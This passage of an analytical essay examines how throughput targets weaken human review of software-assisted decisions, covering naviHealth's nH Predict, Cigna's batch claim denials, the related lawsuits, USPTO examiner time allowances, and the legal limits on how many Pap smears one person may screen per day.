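A case manager could therefore support a longer stay for one patient and still meet the target, but only if unrelated patients left early enough. This is less rigid than a four-hour limit for everyone, but a case manager who is close to missing the target has a reason to send the next doubtful case to a physician instead of approving more days.

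The 2023 target included "short stays", in which patients soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home. If naviHealth compared these with the full estimate, as seems likely, a patient who relapsed after three days left the case manager more than 13 days to use for other patients, as the last row shows. The 2022 document didn't mention short stays. If naviHealth left them out of that year's target, the change from 3% to 1% may have tightened the target less than it appears to.

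The meaning of a missed target also depends heavily on whose patients were in the total. Suppose that the estimates are right on average, that individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days, and that 50 of a case manager's patients finish their stays each month. The average of those 50 stays will vary by about 1.1 days by chance, or 7% of 16.6. A case manager who made the right decision every time would still miss the 1% target in about 44% of months. Over tens of thousands of stays, the average would vary very little by chance, so missing the same target would be a reasonable sign that something had changed.

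The spokesperson said the target used company-wide data, which would make it more reasonable than a target for individuals. But STAT's documents list it among a case manager's personal performance goals, and an internal presentation showed how a group of case managers measured against it each month. Former case managers also said supervisors held them to it individually.

The evidence that naviHealth punished staff for missing the length-of-stay target comes from three former case managers, two of them anonymous. The third, occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said the company fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including this one. The company also cited missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so the length-of-stay target may not have been decisive. UnitedHealth says it judges staff on many factors and denies that naviHealth gives employees incentives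 to use a tool to deny care. Its spokesperson said supervisors looked more closely at the reasons when a target was missed.

A penalty short of dismissal could still discourage disagreement. STAT reported that managers had questioned whether employees who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining. Case managers were instructed in one training document that, if a nurse argued that a patient wasn't safe to leave, they should explain that nH Predict's projections came from comparisons with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth says the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question could do that only if case managers could act on a good answer without worrying about their own figures.

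No published document applies the 1% target to physicians. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce documents in court showing that physicians' pay didn't depend on how many requests they approved or denied. This would be good evidence that the physicians' review wasn't subject to that incentive, but the target could still influence the case managers' review. Physicians see only the cases that case managers refer, with records the case managers have assembled. If the target leads a case manager to refer a patient who should have had another week of care, that patient's care depends on whether the physician notices the mistake.

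There is a serious argument for some kind of target. Nursing homes have sometimes kept patients longer than necessary to earn more money. Most patients would also rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection, and one former case manager supported using nH Predict for that reason. Without any benchmark, an insurer would struggle to distinguish a nursing home that keeps patients too long from one with sicker patients.

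nH Predict estimates how long similar patients stayed, which can differ from how long they needed to. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave because they can't afford to remain. Family support and the layout of a patient's home matter too. An insurer can use such an estimate to pick out unusual stays for review. Using it as a target assumes that the earlier patients received the right amount of care.

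### Cigna's batches of denials

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds for each. They used a process called PxDx, after the medical abbreviations for "procedure" and "diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it will cover each one. Software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on each bill against this list, and Cigna pays if they match. Otherwise the claim joins a batch of proposed denials, which a company doctor signs off electronically.

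The doctor's signature has a legal purpose, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed without opening patients' files. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, notes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the patients suing Cigna make a similar allegation.

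At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Doctors may have reviewed some claims carefully and others more quickly. But if they had spent five minutes on each careful review and no time on the rest, they could have carefully reviewed only 1,200 claims, or one in 250.

Signing a batch isn't always nominal review, as Anthropic's 800 similar code fixes suggest. If Cigna's rule for a test is sound and the codes are accurate, most of the denials in a batch may be correct. But a doctor improves on the software only by catching the exceptions, which usually requires the patient's records. For example, a patient might get a vitamin D test for unexplained bone pain when the rule covers only certain bone diseases. The reason for the test is only in the notes, so a doctor who sees just the batch can't tell that this claim is an exception.

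Cigna says critics have misrepresented PxDx. It says the process checks the coding of common, low-cost services, helps doctors get paid faster and uses simple sorting technology, not AI. It also says PxDx doesn't deny anybody care, because the review happens after treatment.

The last point is correct in that a patient whose test is over can't be refused it, whereas someone in a nursing home may have to leave before they can walk. But the PxDx patient may still get a bill, and may skip the test next time. The point about speed explains why Cigna pays matching claims automatically, but not why a doctor needs to sign the others in seconds. Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference to the value of the signature, because a doctor who doesn't open the file isn't reviewing the patient's case.

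Case managers at naviHealth spoke to patients and had their records, so they often had grounds for disagreeing with the estimate, but they reportedly risked their jobs if they departed from it too often. Cigna's doctors had almost no time to find claims that should be removed from a batch, though nobody has reported that Cigna punished them for removing one. Dropping the 1% target could therefore improve review at naviHealth, while Cigna would have to give its doctors more time and show them the patients' records.

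NaviHealth's case managers were also short of time, so the contrast with Cigna is only partial. The case manager with 27 patients had recently had 40, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly. Without the target, case managers would still have been short of time.

### What the "90% error rate" measures

The 90% error rate that articles and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the patients' lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. The plaintiffs make this claim "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't have direct knowledge of it. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

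These two figures together reveal almost nothing about the other denials. Let $a$ be the share of denials that patients appeal, $r$ the share of those appeals that succeed, and $u$ the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrects a mistake and every failed one confirms a correct denial, the share of all denials that were wrong is

$$e = ar + (1-a)u$$

Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. The other 99,800 might all be right or all be wrong, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

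The 0.2% figure is also wrong for these patients. The complaint's footnote cites a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly serve people too young for Medicare. Potter gives 2023 figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval that year. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. On those numbers, at least 9.6% and at most about 98% of denials were wrong. These figures are more informative, but they cover every insurer and mostly concern permission to start treatment, not decisions to end a nursing-home stay.

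People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so 80% or 90% is likely to be much too high for denials in general. But some patients with good cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. A random sample avoids both problems. The inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of denials of advance approval by large Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, hundreds of thousands of the 2023 denials would have been wrong.

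Even a careful denial can be overturned on appeal, because the nursing home may have sent better records the second time or the patient may have got worse. One patient can also account for several reversals. Michelle Freed told STAT that naviHealth would deny payment for her mother's care, the nursing home would win an appeal, and a new denial would arrive the following week. A former case manager said a supervisor had told her to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal. naviHealth says it may issue another denial because something that kept the patient from going home has been resolved, or because it disagrees with the appeal decision.

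Even an accurate figure for wrong denials wouldn't be nH Predict's error rate. The tool predicts how many days of care a patient will need, and most of its predictions may never lead to a dispute. Suppose it makes 1,000 predictions, 900 patients leave on time without complaint, and the other 100 are denied further care, 90 of whom win on appeal. 90% of denials would be wrong, but only 9% of predictions would have led to a wrong denial.

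Reversal rates are better evidence about human review than about the model. If an outside reviewer with the same records regularly reaches a different answer, either the first reviewer missed something or the two are applying different standards. But the rate is useful only while patients feel free to appeal, because a company that discourages appeals will have fewer reversals without making better decisions. Lynch said supervisors tracked how many appeals her patients made and told her there were too many. naviHealth says it asks patients why they appealed only to improve its service.

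### Where the lawsuits stand

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old whose nursing-home cover ended after about 19 days, is the lead plaintiff in a case against UnitedHealth that began in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern breach of contract (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, Becker's). UnitedHealth told customers in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and physicians would decide on their care, and the court has to determine whether the company kept that promise.

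In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined case managers and physicians who make recommendations (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). Elkins rejected UnitedHealth's argument that its case managers' performance measures were irrelevant because only physicians can deny care. UnitedHealth also had to produce internal analyses of nH Predict and identify the staff involved in ending cover for 300 members of the proposed class. Elkins refused requests for the tool's source code and for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees.

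These records aren't public, but they could allow a comparison like the one at MedTech, because naviHealth tightened its target from 3% to 1% between 2022 and 2023. The comparison could show whether case managers approved additional days less often after the change, even if patients were no healthier.

The plaintiffs' evidence so far is weaker. Their lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), cite a Senate investigation in their *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*. The investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. naviHealth started working on UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, so the timing is consistent with naviHealth contributing to the rise. But the pandemic began in the same period, and UnitedHealth points out that the Senate report also covers other tools,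 including one that approves requests automatically. The rise also came before the 1% target.

Elkins gave UnitedHealth until 30 March to produce the documents, then extended the deadline to 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The company blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) scheduled the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. That date may slip, because on 1 September the court (2026) moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and invited proposals for changing later dates.

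The same September ruling let UnitedHealth add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid for insurance because they didn't get the human decisions they were promised. They opposed the late addition in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). If the defence succeeds, it could greatly reduce what the plaintiffs can recover without resolving whether nH Predict influenced anyone's decision. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit, and in August 2025 a judge allowed breach of contract and fraud claims to continue.

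In the Cigna case, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some claims on 31 March 2025 but let the central ones proceed. The plaintiffs say their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. They argue that a batch signature on the software's result didn't amount to such a decision. Drozd found this plausible enough for the case to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

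Lawyers for the two sides reported in a joint request for more time that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026 (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026). They proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna reply by January 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases are sharing witnesses. Neither the Cigna case nor the UnitedHealth case has produced a finding on whether the human review was genuine.

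### What health-insurance rules now require

The principle behind the Medicare rules is older than these tools. In *Fox v. Bowen*, a 1987 case about nursing-home patients, a judge held that each patient was entitled to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy, and that insurers handling Medicare claims couldn't rely on unauthorised blanket rules.

Since January 2024, federal rules have explicitly applied this principle to software in Medicare Advantage. Insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances and can't use an algorithm that ignores them. A physician or another health professional with relevant expertise must review a medical-necessity denial before the insurer issues it. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which oversees the program, told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to predict a length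 of stay but can't end care based on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific about the reviewer's work. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, not software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law covers AI, algorithms and other software tools that insurers use to judge medical necessity, so calling a tool simple sorting technology wouldn't exempt it.

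A doctor could hardly consider all that in 1.2 seconds without opening the file. Cigna might answer that a code mismatch is a billing matter, not a judgement about medical necessity. SB 1120 also has limited reach. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 doesn't cover the nursing-home stays that naviHealth manages for those plans. Federal law also generally exempts employers from such state rules if they pay their workers' medical claims themselves, even if they hire an insurer such as Cigna to process the claims.

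Neither SB 1120 nor the Medicare rules set a minimum time for a review or prohibit a target like naviHealth's. An insurer could give a physician the full file and plenty of time to read it, as both sets of rules intend, and still mark down the case manager who prepared the file if patients stay too long.

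## Patent examiners and the hours allowed for each application

The health-insurance rules set no time for a review, but the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) sets the hours for every application. Examiners get fewer hours each time they move up a grade, so researchers can see how the same person works with less time. The main study covers years before modern AI, but it gives stronger evidence that time pressure weakens review than anything public about Amazon, Anthropic or the insurers.

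A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for up to 20 years. An examiner reads the application, searches earlier patents and publications (known as prior art), and decides whether the invention is new and more than an obvious step from what already existed. The law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner who can't set out a reason to reject it must grant the patent. As a result, examiners who run short of time will tend to approve applications. At Cigna, by contrast, the default was denial, because that was what the software proposed.

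### How the office sets the hours

The office gives each technology an "expectancy", the hours that an examiner at grade GS-12 on the federal pay scale should need for one application. According to USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), expectancies run from about 19 to 35 hours. The office then adjusts for grade:

$$\text{hours allowed} = \frac{\text{expectancy}}{\text{position factor}}$$

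The hours allowed for an application are the GS-12 hours divided by the examiner's position factor, which is 0.7 at GS-7, 1.0 at GS-12, and 1.35 for a GS-14 examiner with full authority to sign decisions alone. For an application about artificial intelligence, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) lists 45.1 hours at GS-7, 31.6 at GS-12, and 23.4 at GS-14.

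Examiners earn these hours as credit when they finish a piece of work, and most of the credit comes from the first decision letter. The office scores examiners by dividing this credit by the hours they spent examining. In its example, an examiner who earns 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours scores 105%. Examination took up about 77% of working time in fiscal 2025, or 62 hours in two weeks. A GS-14 examiner, who is allowed 23.4 hours per AI application, has to complete the equivalent of 2.6 in that time, while a GS-7 examiner has to complete 1.4.

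The hours allowed for each application are a throughput target. An examiner may spend 40 hours on a hard application but has to make up the time on others. By contrast, the law caps how many cervical smears a person may read in a day.

### Following the same examiners through promotion

Frakes and Wasserman, both law professors, collected 1.4 million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. A simple comparison of senior and junior examiners would have been misleading, because the people who stay and win promotion may always have been more lenient. They instead compared each examiner with the same examiner at other grades. In simplified form, their regression is

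$$G_{ait} = \mu_i + \lambda_t + \beta_{g(i,t)} + \varepsilon_{ait}$$

Here $G_{ait}$ is 1 if examiner $i$ granted application $a$ in year $t$ and 0 if not. As in the MedTech regression, $\mu_i$ and $\lambda_t$ control for each examiner's usual leniency and office-wide changes from year to year. $\beta_{g(i,t)}$ is the effect of the examiner's grade at the time, measured against GS-7, and $\varepsilon_{ait}$ is the remaining variation. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of 8 to 15 examiners who handle the same technology, so an examiner shouldn't start receiving better inventions after a promotion.

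| Grade | Position factor | Hours for an AI application | Change in grant rate from GS-7, in percentage points | Same change, with years of experience separated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GS-7 | 0.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 0.8 | 39.5 | +2.8 | +1.2 |
| GS-11 | 0.9 | 35.1 | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| GS-12 | 1.0 | 31.6 | +10.2 | +3.2 |
| GS-13 | 1.15 | 27.5 | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 1.25 | 25.3 | +16.1 | +7.7 |
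| GS-14 | 1.35 | 23.4 | +19.0 | +10.8 |

The study reports that the grant rate rises by 9 to 19 percentage points as the time per application roughly halves. A rise of 19 points is large, given that examiners granted 68% of applications overall. The 9-point estimate comes from following only examiners who climbed from GS-7 to GS-14 during the period.

The last two columns differ mostly in the early grades. New examiners are often promoted every year, so they gain their first years of experience as their hours are first cut, and the two effects are hard to separate in the regression. From GS-12 upward, examiners stay at each grade for longer. Between GS-12 and GS-14 the columns are close, with rises of 8.8 and 7.6 points for a 26% cut in hours.

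Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7. This uses the 19-point estimate, and the 10.8-point estimate would give a reduction roughly half as large. In their later comments to the office, *Comments on Examination Time Goals* (2017), they put the number at 40,000.

### Less searching and more doubtful patents

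If lack of time explains the extra grants, examiners with less time should also do less of the slowest work. Rejecting an invention as obvious is especially slow because the examiner usually has to combine several documents and explain why a skilled person would have put them together, whereas a single earlier document is enough to show that an invention isn't new. Obviousness made up 45% of the grounds for rejection on average, and its share was 4.4 percentage points lower for examiners at GS-14 than for those at GS-7.

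The study measures searching by the share of prior art listed on a granted patent that the examiner found, rather than the applicant. This share averaged 55% and fell by 4 points between the same two grades. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that the measure is crude. It counts documents regardless of relevance and leaves out every application the examiner rejected. Both declines are also small compared with the halving of time. Examiners seem to have kept up most of their searching, perhaps by working faster, or the measures may miss much of what they dropped.

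The evidence on the quality of the extra patents is harder to interpret. Owners must pay to renew a patent, and they tend to abandon the ones that aren't worth the fee. Patents granted at GS-14 were about 22 percentage points less likely than those granted at GS-7 to survive the four-year renewal, and 42 points less likely to survive the eight-year one. Other patents also cited the GS-14 patents slightly less, although citations rose across the early grades.

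The eight-year figure is too large for the extra patents alone to explain. On the study's estimates, an office staffed at GS-7 hours would grant about 54% of applications, and GS-14 examiners would grant about 73%. The extra patents would make up about a quarter of those granted at GS-14, so even if owners abandoned all of them, the renewal rate could fall by only 26 points. Either something else lowered renewals as examiners were promoted, or the estimate is too high. The renewal regressions don't separate years of experience from grade, which may partly explain the mismatch.

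Renewal also measures commercial value, while examiners judge whether a patent meets the legal requirements. An owner may drop a valid patent because the product failed. The study therefore assumes, without directly showing, that examiners with enough time mostly reach the right answer. If GS-7 examiners reject too many good applications, some of the later rise in grants corrects that mistake.

### Whether time is the cause

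Promotion to GS-14 changes the hours an examiner is allowed, but the examiner is also better paid, probably more confident, and no longer needs anyone else's signature. Any of these other changes might lead to more grants.

Frakes and Wasserman give good reason to doubt that experience or pay explains the rise in grant rates after promotion. The grant rate jumps at each promotion, then drifts down while the examiner stays at the same grade. At GS-14 it starts 11 percentage points above its level in the first years at GS-12, and from the ninth year on it is about 7 points below that starting level. To explain this pattern, experience alone would have to raise the grant rate at promotion and lower it afterwards. Pay also rises within a grade, but without a similar jump in grants. The pattern fits examiners who gradually learn to write rejections in the time they have, until the next promotion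 cuts that time again. It could also fit a burst of confidence after promotion, though the confidence would have to wear off over many years.

Looser supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. Examiners gain formal authority to sign alone only at the last two promotions, and grants had been rising before that. But supervisors may informally relax as an examiner becomes more senior, and Frakes and Wasserman can't observe this. They reply that obviousness rejections fell the most, while rejections of inventions that have no use, or are of a kind the law doesn't let anyone patent, didn't fall. However, rejections for an inadequate description, which also need no search of prior art, did begin to fall around GS-13, and an examiner cutting corners would presumably skip the most laborious work first. Their other reply is more convincing. For supervision to explain the pattern, supervisors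 would have to relax at once on promotion and then slowly become stricter with the same person.

The promotion from GS-12 to ordinary GS-13 doesn't change signing authority, and it comes late enough to separate the effect of shorter hours from that of experience reasonably well. It cuts hours by 13%, and the grant rate rises by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the regression. If each equal percentage cut in time has the same effect, halving the hours would add about 7 to 19 points, close to the study's own range. This suggests that the new signing powers don't account for most of the result, though the doubt about informal supervision remains.

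In their 2017 comments, the researchers cautioned that separating the effects of experience from those of promotion is "a very challenging statistical exercise", especially in the lower grades. Looking only at the weeks around a promotion would help in principle, but an application takes months or years to decide, so an examiner may handle part of it under each allowance. The researchers urged the office to run controlled experiments. They also suggested giving senior examiners more time and junior ones less, which would leave the total unchanged, or phasing in each cut over a year.

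The evidence makes it likely that having less time caused examiners to review applications less carefully and grant more of them. The size of the effect is uncertain, perhaps by a factor of two. The result fits the multitask model, in which people shift effort from work that is hard to measure to work that earns them credit.

### What auditors found in 2025

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly chosen patent examiners. The examiners said the patent office values output above quality, according to *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality* (2025). The patent office pays bonuses for output and timeliness but has nothing similar for quality. In most groups, examiners said they often don't finish a thorough search.

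Examiners in every group also described working unpaid hours or working during paid leave. The target depends on recorded examination hours, so an examiner who works on applications during leave gets more done without raising the target. Official hours therefore understate how long some reviews take, and any employer that sets targets from such records may conclude that the existing allowance is enough.

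Applicants can exploit the time limits too. Examiners earn 1.25 of the 2 credits for an application when they send the first decision letter, and at most 0.5 for each later letter. Some examiners told GAO that applicants rewrite their claims (the sentences that define what the patent covers) after the first rejection, knowing that the examiner has little time left. One examiner had four hours for what was in effect a new application. Patent office officials explained the rewriting differently, saying that applicants invest more in their claims once they know an invention will sell.

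The office checks examiners' work, but its method makes it difficult to fail. For an examiner at GS-12 or above, it calculates an error rate by dividing the number of reviewed decisions with a clear error by all the decisions the examiner issued that year, including those nobody reviewed. The rate must not exceed 6.49%. An average examiner issues about 140 decisions a year, and a supervisor has to review at least eight. If the supervisor reviews only eight and finds a clear error in each, the rate is 8 ÷ 140, or 5.7%, and the examiner passes. Supervisors may also coach an examiner about an error instead of counting it. In fiscal 2023, about 84% of examiners received one of the top two quality ratings.

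A separate team reviews a random sample of about 12,000 decisions a year. In fiscal 2023, it found that 84% met all four main legal requirements. This is better evidence of quality than the ratings, but GAO found that the team's managers mostly re-examine findings of error and rarely recheck decisions the reviewers passed.

The office had increased the time allowed in 2019, by about 9% on average. The number of decisions its reviewers found faulty fell by 27% between fiscal 2020 and 2023. This fits the promotion study, but the office also changed how it appraised examiners in those years and never tested which change helped. Officials told GAO that more time would bring diminishing returns and that applicants were satisfied. Applicants are poor judges of whether examiners need more time, because a patent granted in error benefits them and harms their competitors. The office called balancing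 quality, time and cost a "well-documented challenge" in a response quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025).

### Higher requirements for fiscal 2026

Six months after the audit, the office raised its output requirements. Examiners now need 100% of their production goal for a "fully successful" rating, up from 95%, according to USPTO. The factor for GS-15 examiners also rose from 1.35 to 1.45. Together, the changes require 13% more output from a GS-15 examiner who does just enough to earn that rating. With an expectancy of 31.6 hours, that examiner can now spend at most 21.8 hours on an average application, down from 24.6.

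The office also cut back on extra time. It used to add an hour for each interview with an applicant, but now it adds only one hour for interviews per application unless a supervisor approves more. Examiners used to get an extra hour when an applicant's list of prior art reached 10 pages, but now the list has to contain 50 documents.

Some of the changes should strengthen review. Production and quality each rose from 30% to 40% of an examiner's rating, while meeting deadlines for individual actions now counts for less. Supervisors must carry out four in-depth reviews per examiner each quarter instead of two. If the office has kept its old formula and threshold, an examiner with 140 decisions can now pass with errors in 9 of the 16 reviewed, but fails with 10. Supervisors also check every first decision by senior examiners before it goes out. This can catch a mistake in time, but it doesn't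 cover later decisions, and most successful applications are approved after an initial rejection and an amendment.

The pressure comes from a backlog that reached about 838,000 unexamined applications in January 2025. In April 2026 USPTO announced that it had cut the backlog to 776,995 "while improving quality". By August it was about 756,000. But GAO's *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality*, published in November 2026, found that applicants were waiting 11% longer for a final decision than in January 2025. Examiners and others told the auditors that the higher requirements and reduced training could lower quality and drive people out. Annual attrition had risen from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in 2025. The people who gave these warnings have a stake in the matter, and the auditors did not measure a fall in quality.

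### Where time saved by AI would go

Examiners have had an AI tool that finds documents similar to an application since at least 2022, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda*. They had run more than 1.3 million queries on the USPTO's AI search features by September 2023. Like MedTech, the office counted use, but GAO found that it had not assessed whether the tools helped examiners find better prior art. In surveys from 2023, examiners said the tools made examination take longer and weren't yet useful, though those surveys are weak evidence about the tools of late 2026.

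The office has since expanded AI search and begun a pilot that sends applicants up to ten AI-selected documents before examination starts. By mid-April 2026, the office had received only 169 requests for the pilot's 3,200 places. One attorney said in a comment to IPWatchdog that seven of the ten documents missed "by miles", but one complaint isn't enough to judge how well the search works.

An examiner given a list of ten documents by an AI can open them and discard the irrelevant ones fairly quickly. If the list omits the one document that would defeat the application, the examiner has to search again to discover this, which takes much longer, and an examiner who skips that search will probably grant the patent. Relying on the list could still be better than a hurried search by hand if the AI finds documents that the examiner would have missed.

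In a hypothetical example, AI cuts search time by a quarter without lowering quality. Searching takes about 40% of an examiner's hours, so AI saves 2.3 hours on a 23.4-hour application. For a GS-14 examiner who had been doing the minimum, the increase in the requirement from 95% to 100% takes away 1.2 of those hours. For a GS-15, the new requirements take away 2.8 hours, more than AI saved.

The office's plan for fiscal 2026 doesn't reserve any time saved by AI for closer examination, and neither the plan nor the auditors' published findings measure where such time goes, so what happens in practice is unknown. The stated aim is mostly speed. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that the acting commissioner for patents, Barry Schindler, said in October 2026 that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the process to one year, because "you can pick up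 the phone and have conversations". Conversations with applicants might help examiners understand an invention, but the office has just restricted the credit examiners get for them.

The GS-15 change could provide some of the missing evidence. From October 2025, GS-15 examiners had to work about 7% faster relative to GS-14 examiners, and no promotion coincided with the change to confound the comparison. Both groups faced the 100% standard and the new checks on first decisions. If the GS-15 group's grant rate rose relative to the GS-14 group's, or reviewers found more errors in its work, the extra output would have come at least partly from weaker examination. If neither changed, better tools or spare capacity may have made up for the lost time. The office already has the records to make this comparison, including how often each examiner used the AI search.

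## The legal cap on Pap smears screened per day

US law limits how many cervical smears one person may read per day. This is a workload cap, whereas the patent office sets a minimum amount of work for its examiners. The cap predates modern AI, but for more than twenty years it has also covered slides that a machine examines first. Researchers have measured what happens when the people checking those slides work faster.

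A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, spread on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a specialist in examining cells, searches the slide under a microscope for early signs of cancer, such as nuclei that are too large, too dark or oddly shaped. A slide can hold tens of thousands of cells. Most slides have no abnormal cells, and those that do may have only a few.

If the cytotechnologist misses those few cells, the laboratory reports the slide as negative and files it. The woman feels well, so she has no reason to question the result, and she may not have another test for several years. Precancerous changes usually take years to become cancer, so the mistake may go unnoticed until a later smear shows something serious. By contrast, a patient whose insurer wrongly stops paying for care knows about the decision and can appeal.

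### The 1987 investigation and the law that followed

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal published an article headlined "Cut-rate Pap mills process slides using screeners with incentive to rush", which described women harmed by smears that laboratories had wrongly reported as negative. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) credits the article with opening the way to a new era of laboratory regulation. Some of those laboratories had workloads of around 200 slides a day or more, according to *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012). In an interview with Paxton, the pathologist Ann Moriarty recalled that some employers paid by the case and others set quotas of more than 200 slides. A screener examining 200 slides in eight hours without automated help has 2.4 minutes for each one.

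Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, and detailed regulations followed in the early 1990s. The cytology rules, in *Laboratory Requirements*, work as follows:

- Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory where they work.
- A screener must take at least eight hours over 100 slides. The limit shrinks in proportion for anyone who screens for less time, so four hours allows 50.
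- A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on that person's accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months.
- A second qualified person must re-examine at least 10% of the negative cases before the results go out, including some from women at higher risk.
- When a woman turns out to have a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must look again at any negative slides it still has from her previous five years.

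The number 100 had little scientific basis. Birdsong says there was no robust data to base a standard on, but that laboratories clearly needed a limit.

### Why the cap may not be a target

The regulation says that the 100-slide maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". Without this sentence, an employer could obey the cap and still require everyone to read 100 slides a day, including people who need more than 4.8 minutes a slide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves the screening machines, goes further in *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* (2010), which says that laboratories should never use the limit as a daily productivity expectation.

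Some laboratories have treated the legal daily limit as a target. At a federal advisory meeting in 2012, the director of a training programme described a cytotechnologist whose employer threatened dismissal for not reaching the laboratory's upper screening rate, according to minutes published by the CDC, the federal public health agency. The committee had no data on how common this was.

The wording also allows something close to a target. The pathologist Tarik Elsheikh (2015) explains that some laboratories set productivity "expectations", which regulators don't usually consider illegal because they vary from person to person and don't require a daily minimum. A screener whose manager expects 95 slides may see little difference between that and a required minimum.

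Staff can easily exceed the cap without being noticed. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch one of its own staff screening too many slides. Laboratories check whether anyone has screened more than 100 but often forget to adjust that limit for the hours worked. If an inspector finds a breach, the laboratory has to bear the expense of re-screening every slide that person read that day.

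### When a machine chooses where to look

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and picks 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the cytotechnologist to examine. If all 22 look normal, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative without searching the rest. If anything looks abnormal, they must examine the whole slide, a step called full manual review. A competing machine, approved in 2008, picks ten fields.

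The FDA allowed 200 slides a day on the first machine, twice the manual limit. That figure came from a trial with eight cytotechnologists, most of whom screened for only four to six hours a day. The researchers scaled up the results to eight hours, which assumes that nobody gets tired. The fastest cytotechnologist's rate of 230 slides a day was scaled up from an average of about 120 in 4.2 hours, according to figures in Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*.

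Laboratories and inspectors then disagreed about how to count a slide that needed both steps, so in 2010 the FDA settled on three weights. A slide on which the cytotechnologist examines only the fields counts as 0.5, one that gets only a full manual review counts as 1, and one that gets both counts as 1.5. The total may not exceed 100. If every slide goes through the machine and a share $m$ then needs full review, the number of real slides $N$ that a person may read is

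$$N = \frac{100}{0.5(1-m) + 1.5m} = \frac{100}{0.5 + m}$$

| Share needing full review | Real slides allowed in eight hours | Average time per slide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 200 | 2.4 minutes |
| 10% | 166 | 2.9 minutes |
| 20% | 142 | 3.4 minutes |
| 50% | 100 | 4.8 minutes |

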